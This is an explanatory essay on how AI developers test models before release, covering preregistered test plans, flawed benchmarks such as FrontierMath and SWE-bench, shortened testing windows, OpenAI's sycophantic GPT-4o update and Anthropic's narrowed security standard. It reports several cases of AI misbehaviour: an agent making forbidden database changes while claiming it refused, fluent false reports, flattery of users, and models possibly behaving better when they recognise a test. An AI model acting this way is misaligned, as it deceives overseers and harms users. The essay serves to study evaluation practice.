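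A company that wants to release its own model cannot test someone else's next model instead, but it can tune its test suite on older models and register the suite before it has a release candidate. An outside tester can register before getting access. Settings tuned on an old model may not suit a new one, but Thomas and colleagues found little sign of this in the diary task. When they built real effects into the data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the original model did. Labelling diaries is much simpler than the long tasks in a dangerous-capability test, so the problem may be worse there.

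### Changing a registered plan

Researchers who register a plan often have to change it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether language models act on their own moral judgments, made 17 amendments to its first plan and 17 to its second. Its amendment log records whether the relevant data already existed at the time of each change. Four changes to the second plan came after the data had been examined, and the study reports each one beside the original choice.

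*Patching the Protocol* (2026) describes a log in which researchers may only add entries at the end. Each dated entry must state how the change affects data already collected. The protocol also reserves some data for a final check and uses a software counter to limit each rule to one attempt at it. This would prevent the repeated attempts that helped the bad assistant in the binomial example.

Calling a whole study "preregistered" can hide whether each part of the plan was fixed before the model runs or only before the analysis. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), the researchers hashed every version of the plan before the runs or analysis it governed, but only the first three versions came before any model runs. Version 1.11, from 12 November, governs a new analysis of runs already recorded.

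Repairs to the test software need a stricter rule. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested whether AI agents damage a company's database while doing office tasks. He developed the test on four models and reserved three he had never run. Under his plan, if anyone repaired the software after a reserved model had run, that model no longer counted as reserved and the test had to restart on a fresh one. Otherwise someone could notice a model's poor result, find a fault that explained it and repair only that fault.

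Khurdi had already found a serious fault in the software he built on. When a run ended in an error, the program restarted it from scratch and kept only the last attempt, so an agent that damaged the database and then crashed could get another chance. He limited the program to one attempt.

The finding Khurdi most wanted to report also failed his frozen criteria. Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused, and Khurdi suspected that agents in general did this. But the two reserved models named in the criterion caused damage in 16 runs and claimed to have refused in only one of them, so he reported the behaviour as peculiar to the Llama family in his data.

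The plan called for a rerun of any combination of model and task in which more than 20% of runs ended in errors. Three combinations exceeded this limit, and Khurdi kept them and disclosed the breach. The plan also required that, when an agent sometimes causes damage, the average chance of a single run looking clean exceed 50%, but it did not say how to calculate that average. Weighting each combination equally gives 57.5%, while weighting by the number of damaging runs gives 49.4%. Hashing a plan preserves its wording but does not resolve ambiguities, so someone should work through the criteria on invented data before the freeze.

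Graders need the same control, especially when the grader is a language model that its provider may update. Zhang checked the model name on every call, which catches some of these updates. Zhang also used two graders from different companies and decided in advance that people would review the disputed cases if the graders disagreed more than 25% of the time. Under the rules in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers may add experiments later but may not change the threshold for a main result after seeing that result.

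Even a correctly timed amendment can let a poor test through. The plan for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had two quality gates, which required people to judge 95% of the correct answers as correct and 95% agreement with the automatic scorer. A human audit found 57% and 70%, respectively. The researchers dropped both gates and reported the figures instead, without changing the scorer. No model had yet seen a test item, so they could not have been favouring one. But in a deployment review, the team should not rely on a suite with figures that low until it has repaired it.

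### FrontierMath: errors in 42% of problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute, with funding from OpenAI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. It released the result on 12 June, as recorded in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The original totals in the table are derived from the figures in that source.

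| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary of Epoch's posts, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch first published new scores for selected notable models and promised more. It also kept the first version available, so readers can compare scores for any model tested on both versions.

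They need both scores because removing problems can raise a model's percentage even if none of its answers improve. Suppose an old model solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 40%, and none of the seven that Epoch removed. Its score on the remaining 43 is 47%. If its reported score were left at 40%, a new model that solved 19 of the 43, or 44%, would appear to be better even though it had solved fewer problems.

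### OpenAI's audits and METR's correction

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair faults in real software, using automatic tests to check each repair. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped relying on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the tasks models still failed were hard or broken.

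OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or 16.4% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model was less than three points below that. But a model that had seen the official solution might pass even a faulty test, and OpenAI found that training data increasingly contained the set's problems and solutions.

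OpenAI recommended a different test suite, SWE-bench Pro, and audited it too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* applies that estimate to the 731 public tasks, which gives about 219. Some of the tasks' tests accept only one way of writing the solution. OpenAI's audit of Verified covered only about a quarter of its tasks, so the estimate for Pro does not show that Pro is worse than Verified.

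Neither figure shows how much a repair would change a given model's score. OpenAI abandoned Verified instead of correcting it, so it produced no new scores to compare with the old ones. A company whose release criteria include a Verified score would have to choose a new test and pass mark.

Corrections can also lower results. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A correction it made in March 2026 cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The earlier values remain in a table it published in January. If an error is in the calculation rather than the tasks, a team that has saved its raw results can recompute old and new estimates without rerunning any model.

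### Repairing a test during a review

Suppose a new model must score at least as well as the current one on 100 problems. The current model scores 80 and the new one 78. The team reviews the new model's 22 failures, finds four in which the answer key was wrong, and raises its score to 82, above the current model's 80. But the same corrections might raise the current model's score to 84, in which case the new model still fails.

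The team also looked only at failures. A wrong answer key can accept a wrong answer as well as reject a correct one, and any wrongly accepted answers would be among the new model's 78 successes. OpenAI's audit of Verified has the same limitation because it concentrated on tasks that models often failed. Epoch's review covered the whole set.

A fairer procedure has three steps:

1. **Freeze the fault report.** People who do not know which problems the candidate failed list every fault and its correction. They check all the problems or a random sample. The team dates and hashes the list before anyone recalculates a score.
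2. **Run every compared model on both versions.** If only the answer key has changed, the team can regrade saved answers. If the wording or the test software has changed, the models have to answer again, with the same number of runs for each.
3. **Publish both sets of results**, together with the list of corrected and removed problems.

If the candidate passes both the original and corrected versions of the suite, or fails both, the repair does not affect the decision. If it passes only the corrected version, the reviewers should record an amendment and explain why they trust the correction. They may also need to reconsider the pass mark, since a mark set when faulty problems lowered every score will be easier to reach after the repair.

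A developer may require extra safeguards once a model scores above a threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. If the test rejects correct answers, the model will look less capable than it is and may not get those safeguards. OpenAI uses capability tests in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Until the team finishes repairing the test, it should assume that the model could have solved the faulty problems.

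Rerunning old models can be difficult. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

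A tester can check repaired software by reproducing a known score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found and fixed several faults in its test software during its first large runs on SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS validated its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Matching scores make a fault in the software less likely, but they cannot reveal a faulty task, because it would affect both testers in the same way.

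### Can a model learn the test?

The main objection to freezing a suite is that developers learn what is in it. They can train a model on similar problems, or the problems themselves can end up in the training data by accident, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The score then rises without a matching improvement in ordinary use. A model might also recognise a familiar safety test and behave more carefully than it would with real users.

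One remedy is to keep the problems secret. FrontierMath provides some evidence about whether this works, because OpenAI has access to only part of it. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which predates the corrections, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 that it had (11%). Training on the visible problems should have produced the opposite pattern.

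Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. A split at least this favourable to the hidden problems would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Still, the comparison was possible only because some of the problems were hidden.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors. Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, so readers could not check most of the 147 that needed correction or removal. A tester who uses a company's model over the internet still reveals the secret problems to that company. A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if the question is new to it.

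Another way to prevent memorisation is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, the only model whose result they single out, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

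This protection weakens as solutions are published. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. As of 29 October, no model Epoch AI had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all the solutions appeared after that. Models with later cutoffs may have been trained on them. The method also requires a reliable way to check new answers, and there is no equivalent of Lean for judging whether a model gave a distressed user good advice.

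### A fixed core with open-ended testing

A developer can instead keep a fixed core of tests and let other testers look for failures however they like. The core shows whether known faults have returned and allows comparisons between models. The other testers can change their approach as they learn how the model behaves, so the developer cannot train for a particular set of questions.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automatic checker for an AI agent system in which an internal error sometimes turns into a fluent but false report. Wu, who runs the system, built the checker from past incidents. Its fixed rules caught all six known failures in his test set and raised no false alarms on four sound reports, but missed all four failures of a new kind. With only four such cases, the true detection rate for new failures could still be as high as about 50%.

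While the checker was in live use, two open-ended reviews of the system's code produced 14 findings and 15 further candidates. One fault could have made the assistant cite notes that the user had deleted. The checker raised no alarms in its 12 observed days, so Wu reported its live accuracy as undefined, as his registered plan specified, instead of claiming a perfect record. During the project, people found ten hidden faults in the checker by reading its output and reviewing its code. Its normal operation revealed none of them.

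The comparison is uneven because the reviewers examined code while the checker read finished reports. Wu also built the checker, ran the system and judged the results himself, with help from an AI model. But Khurdi found a similar gap in a larger test. In one of his tasks, an agent had to wait for a board's approval before changing a computer system. The original benchmark checked only the status of that change and whether a related incident had been reopened. The three reserved models damaged other parts of the database in 18 of their 20 harmful runs, and the benchmark counted all 18 as successes. Khurdi found them by comparing the entire database before and after each run.

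Open-ended testing cannot have a pass mark like 2 failures in 100, because the number of failures depends on how skilled the testers are and how long they search. A developer can still set in advance the hours of testing, the testers' access and the kinds of finding that would block a release. Wu does not require his checker to catch new kinds of failure to pass, because that requirement would tempt someone to reclassify the hard cases. He records the cases it misses, and each can move into the core once a rule catches it.

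## OpenAI in 2025: shorter testing and the GPT-4o update

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days to examine its new models. Two weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. More testing time alone would probably not have stopped the update, because OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery and the company released the model even though some of its expert testers thought it behaved oddly.

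### Days instead of months

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person who knew about the GPT-4 tests recalls that they revealed dangerous capabilities two months in, long after a one-week test would have ended.

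The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two other complaints. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to see what a determined person could make them do, but had tested only older, less capable models this way. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

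OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had sped up the process. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can shorten only part of the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes three tiers of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and full testing by outside experts can take several weeks. AISI uses the quick tests to decide where the slower ones are needed, and warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. A developer that allows only a few days therefore has no time to follow up a worrying result.

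### How long outside testers had

Developers and testers have published some of the testing dates. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected them with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked the results, so individual entries may be wrong. METR appears most often in the collection. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

| Model and release date | Tester | Documented access or testing time |
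|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 and 12 days, ending 9 September |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September |
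| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, with a first checkpoint on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, with two checkpoints |

Many developers disclose no dates, so these models may not be typical. The entries for o3 also seem to conflict with the Financial Times report that some testers had less than a week with that model, but both can be true because a developer may give different groups different amounts of time.

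METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the release, which matches the 20 business days that an EU code of practice suggests as a minimum for most evaluations. It spent three weeks on the evaluation and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI then had six days before the launch to act on them, which was enough time to postpone it but not to retrain the model and repeat a three-week evaluation. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than for earlier models.

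A tester with too little time may be unable to reach any conclusion. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Reviewers should count this as a missing result, even though an outside organisation had access to the model.

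In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that longer access lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and repeat runs. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

### When results from a checkpoint carry over

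A developer that wants to give testers four weeks often has to give them an unfinished model, because the final one isn't ready. If it waits for the final version, testers have less time. Testing an earlier checkpoint is reasonable if the developer can show that later training did not change the results enough to matter.

Whether test results from an earlier version of a model carry over to the released version depends partly on what the test measures. A model acquires most of its general knowledge in a long first stage called pre-training, then learns how to respond to people in post-training. Developers usually spend the last weeks before a release on post-training, which can change whether the model refuses a request, how it uses tools and how much it praises the user. Results on factual knowledge are therefore more likely to carry over than results on behaviour. But post-training can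 also improve reasoning, so no capability result can be assumed to carry over.

Whether a developer can rely on a checkpoint's test result also depends on how far the score is from the threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model scores 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A checkpoint scores 20%, and no comparable stretch of training has raised the score by more than 5 points. The final model would have to gain 30 points to reach the threshold, so the developer can reasonably rely on the earlier result. If the checkpoint had scored 47%, the developer would have to test the final model.

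OpenAI applied similar reasoning to a "pro" setting of GPT-5, which runs the same model with more computing for each answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats safety results for the ordinary thinking model as strong proxies for the pro setting, and OpenAI did not rerun those tests. It did run biology tests on the pro setting, because the model was near the threshold for extra safeguards and more computing could raise its scores. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same policy, with separate tests where the pro setting could materially affect the risk.

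For behaviour, a developer can run the full suite on the checkpoint and repeat a sample on the final model, but the sample has to be large enough to detect small changes. Suppose late training raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 5%. In 20 independent runs, the developer would see at least one harmful answer only 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model still at 1% would also produce at least one 18% of the time, so a single failure would be hard to interpret. If the rate had risen to 20%, the developer would see at least one 99% of the time.

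The same model weights can also give different results under different settings. OpenAI ran the capability tests for its Preparedness Framework with GPT-5 set to its maximum verbosity, which is above the highest setting available to outside programmers. This is cautious in a test for dangerous capabilities, because longer answers may reveal more of what the model can do, but in a public comparison it makes a model look better.

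The released version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it, well below OpenAI's highest claim, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had used more computing power for its highest score, and had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI used a newer version of the test, so the difference in computing power may not explain the whole gap. In September 2026, OpenAI still warned that its published scores might differ slightly from those of the model in ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

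A system card should therefore name the checkpoint and settings behind each result. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that the data in OpenAI's card did not describe the released o1 model. He could not tell whether OpenAI had run many of the important tests on that version.

### Why the GPT-4o update flattered users

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

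The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI's preliminary explanation, given in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery (called "sycophancy" in AI research). The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

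OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's flattery was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this quickly because it had kept a complete earlier version and ran the model on its own servers.

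The version OpenAI restored was also a poor baseline. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that this March version was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering.

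A review that compares each update only with the previous version can miss gradual drift. If the criteria allow each update to give flattering answers 3 percentage points more often than the last, five updates can add 15 points without failing a review. The team also needs a fixed limit or a comparison with an older version it knows is acceptable.

### What the reviewers knew before the release

OpenAI released the same model it had tested, so mismatched checkpoints were not the problem. The candidate, known internally as HH, went through four kinds of checks.

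| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | A small share of users received the new model | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
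| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

Engineers had trained the model partly on what users liked, and the A/B test measured the same thing. If people enjoy flattery in the moment, both measures improve as the model becomes more flattering. A larger A/B test would have had the same weakness, because it would only have measured that preference more precisely.

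Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion was never entered in the formal test record, but then the people deciding on the release may have seen only a vague complaint.

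OpenAI considered withholding the update because the testers had doubts, but released it because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Even a test might not have stopped the update. OpenAI treated safety evaluations as grounds for blocking a release, but used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress, and it could easily have used a sycophancy test the same way.

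OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the change in advance. Charnock and colleagues suggest that minor updates may need only light outside testing. The GPT-4o update illustrates how hard it is to decide which updates are minor before testing them, though outside testers looking for dangerous capabilities would probably not have measured flattery anyway.

### A specification without a test

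OpenAI publishes a specification for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025). The version in force at the time was dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. According to OpenAI, it explicitly discourages sycophancy. The Decoder reported that the February version already called for the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. Reviewers therefore already had a written standard they could use to object to HH.

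In some ways the Model Spec works well as a frozen specification. Each version has a date, and the document instructs a model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones. Reviewers can therefore tell which version applies to a candidate, even if OpenAI publishes a new one before the review.

But OpenAI describes the Model Spec as continuously updated and acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it, so a candidate cannot fail just for departing from it. The release criteria have to state how much of each kind of departure is acceptable, and for flattery there was neither a test nor a limit.

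OpenAI had extensive tests for privacy, disallowed content and which instructions take priority, but none for sycophancy. Freezing the specification and the evaluation suite separately would not have revealed this gap. To find it, someone has to go through the specification and write beside each requirement the test that covers it, the pass mark and whether failure blocks a release. Reviewers could then have asked for a sycophancy test, or recorded an exception and given a reason for proceeding without one.

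### What OpenAI promised, and what it later published

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists OpenAI's first promises: more user testing before release, changes to its training and system prompts, and broader evaluations. OpenAI made more specific commitments in its longer account of 2 May, and later system cards provide evidence on some of them.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | The GPT-5 card of August 2025 reports results from fixed prompts and from live use |
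| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release | The same card reports hallucination and deception rates, without pass marks |
| Improve tests of whether models follow the Model Spec | An October 2025 addendum introduces new test sets, including one for emotional reliance |
| Explain incremental updates and their known limitations | The addendum compares the default model of 15 August with the update of 3 October |

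On the fixed prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April A/B test had no such measure of flattery and showed only whether people liked the answers.

The results show improvement over a model that was too flattering, but OpenAI gives no score at which it would have stopped the release. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test result, the model could have learned to score well while still flattering users in ways the grader missed. Measurements from live use reduce this concern only if they rely on a different grader or on people.

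OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* is also evidence that the company now publishes safety results for some changes between major releases. OpenAI's other promises were to give expert testing more weight, to question scores that conflict with it, and sometimes to offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers. Test scores cannot show whether managers kept the first two of these promises.

The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits had been one of the measures on which HH did best.

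### Should an expert's doubt block a release?

OpenAI would have released the same model under a strict rule that only frozen tests count, because HH had done well in the formal tests and only the informal evidence counted against it. Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, especially ones as hard to measure as tone. At Thiokol, Boisjoly was likewise right to oppose a cold launch, although he could not quantify the danger.

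However, there are good reasons to distrust informal judgement. Engineers cannot easily fix a model that "felt" off, or show that they have fixed it. Testers may just dislike a new style, and OpenAI's testers had complained about style. People also remember this case because the testers were right, and OpenAI has not published how often its experts doubted updates that later caused no trouble.

Suppose one update in ten is bad, and the testers raise doubts about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Then 31% of the updates they doubt would be bad, compared with 3% of the others. Rejecting every doubted update would discard many good ones, but ignoring the doubts would be careless when the risk is about ten times higher, so the sensible response is to delay the release briefly and run a new test.

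Staff could have tested the testers' doubts about HH by writing a hundred prompts that invite flattery, such as a request for an opinion on a poor business plan. Graders could then have compared answers from HH and older versions without knowing which model wrote them, which would have produced evidence that others could check. This would have taken days, and delaying a personality update by a week does little harm. A team can agree in advance who may request such a delay, how long it may last and what kind of result would end it.

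As with the Shuttle, adding a condition cannot let through a candidate that would otherwise have failed. Informal judgement is riskier when reviewers use it to excuse a poor result. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that the model replacing GPT-4o did significantly worse on tests for threatening hate and sexually exploitative content. Its researchers read the sexual content and judged the violations low in severity. For the hateful content, they noted that an existing model, o4-mini, performed similarly. OpenAI released GPT-5 and promised improvements in both areas.

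Those judgements may have been correct, since a person reading the answers can catch an automatic grader's errors. But comparing a worse result with another model already in use can turn an old weakness into the new standard, a process similar to the one Vaughan described at NASA. Without published pass marks, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 met OpenAI's criteria or received an exception.

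## Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: safety policy changes close to a release

OpenAI published no pass marks with its GPT-5 test results, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the safeguards it requires for dangerous models and keeps a dated log of changes to them. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it had applied that standard. Outsiders can see what changed and when, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the standard before it was narrowed.

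### The Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As Anthropic explained in its Opus 4 announcement, the policy requires the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. The company must also apply them if it has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so an unclear result is enough to require the stricter safeguards.

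Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Each level has a deployment standard, which limits misuse of the product, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters. Under ASL-2, which covered every Claude model before Opus 4, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defended the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous weapons information, along with security meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

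Version 2.1 of the policy, from 31 March 2025, had four main thresholds:

| Area | What the model could do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower | Substantially help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| Weapons, higher | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop them | Beyond ASL-3 |
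| AI research, lower | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable |
| AI research, higher | Dramatically speed up AI progress | Beyond ASL-3 |

The policy was voluntary. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* points out that Anthropic itself judged whether it complied, and that a breach carried no outside penalty except damage to its reputation.

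Anthropic had already reported some breaches in a review published in October 2024. It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, because rushed testers are worse at drawing out what a model can do. That is a sensible reason, but the company could have recorded an exception for the three days and kept the deadline. In one domain, its tests had also not established the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic changed the policy to acknowledge that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence.

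### May 2025, by date

- **Before the release:** Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, spoke to TIME earlier in May, while the company was finalising its safety measures. He said it was trying to be "proactively prepared".
- **14 May:** Version 2.2 of the policy took effect, with a narrower security standard.
- **22 May:** Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Kaplan said the model had advised novices on making biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had.
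- **23 May:** Critics publicly questioned the timing of the amendment.

Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a precaution. It had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, and it said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. But Kaplan said the company could not rule out the risk, and under the policy that uncertainty made ASL-3 compulsory. Anthropic therefore had to meet the security standard in full, so the standard's exact scope mattered.

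### Which attackers the standard covered

Anthropic (2026) describes the 14 May change in its version log as a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote listed attackers whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Before the change, it explicitly listed only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees under a government's control. Afterwards, it listed all state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic counted any employee with any access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated.

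| Attacker | Before 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Organised cybercrime group | Covered | Covered |
| Employee without access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with that access | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee compromised by a state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

Whether the change was minor depends on how many employees had such access. Anthropic did not give a number or explain which systems it meant. The standard barely changed if Anthropic meant a few servers that a small team maintains, but if it meant any system on which a researcher can run an experiment with the weights, the standard may have stopped covering much of the technical staff.

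The change may also have weakened protection against outsiders. The standard still covers criminal gangs, but criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. A company that cannot stop a dishonest researcher may also fail to stop a gang that has stolen a researcher's password.

Some of Anthropic's controls work against both. It requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary, and said on the day of the release that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

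Anthropic justified the amendment by arguing that theft contributes little to the dangers at the ASL-3 thresholds. It said that an amateur who wants help with a weapon is more likely to misuse the chatbot than to steal its weights, and that an AI that automates junior research work is risky whether or not anyone steals it. The critics partly accepted the point about amateurs, but replied that someone might steal the weights for their commercial value and that they could then spread to people with worse motives. They added that a careless rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The critics' objection is stronger for AI research than for amateur weapons, because ASL-3 security has to protect every model up to the next threshold, including models far more capable than Opus 4.

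### Was Anthropic out of compliance before the change?

Critics also inferred from the dates that Anthropic could have been in breach before 14 May. Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place as soon as it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The critics reasoned that if it had already met the old standard, it would have had little reason to relax that standard a week before the release, so its security may have met only the new one.

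The critics treated this as a suspicion and listed several ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

- It had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to maintain.
- It deleted any copies of the weights outside its most secure storage until the amendment took effect.
- A late security assessment found a weakness, and temporary measures covered it until the amendment.
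- It decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May. The critics thought this would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

Anthropic's public explanations don't rule out any of these. Anthropic explains in its log what the amendment changed, and says in its release announcement only that it decided on ASL-3 "in the lead up to" the release. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know the date of that decision and the state of Anthropic's security on that day.

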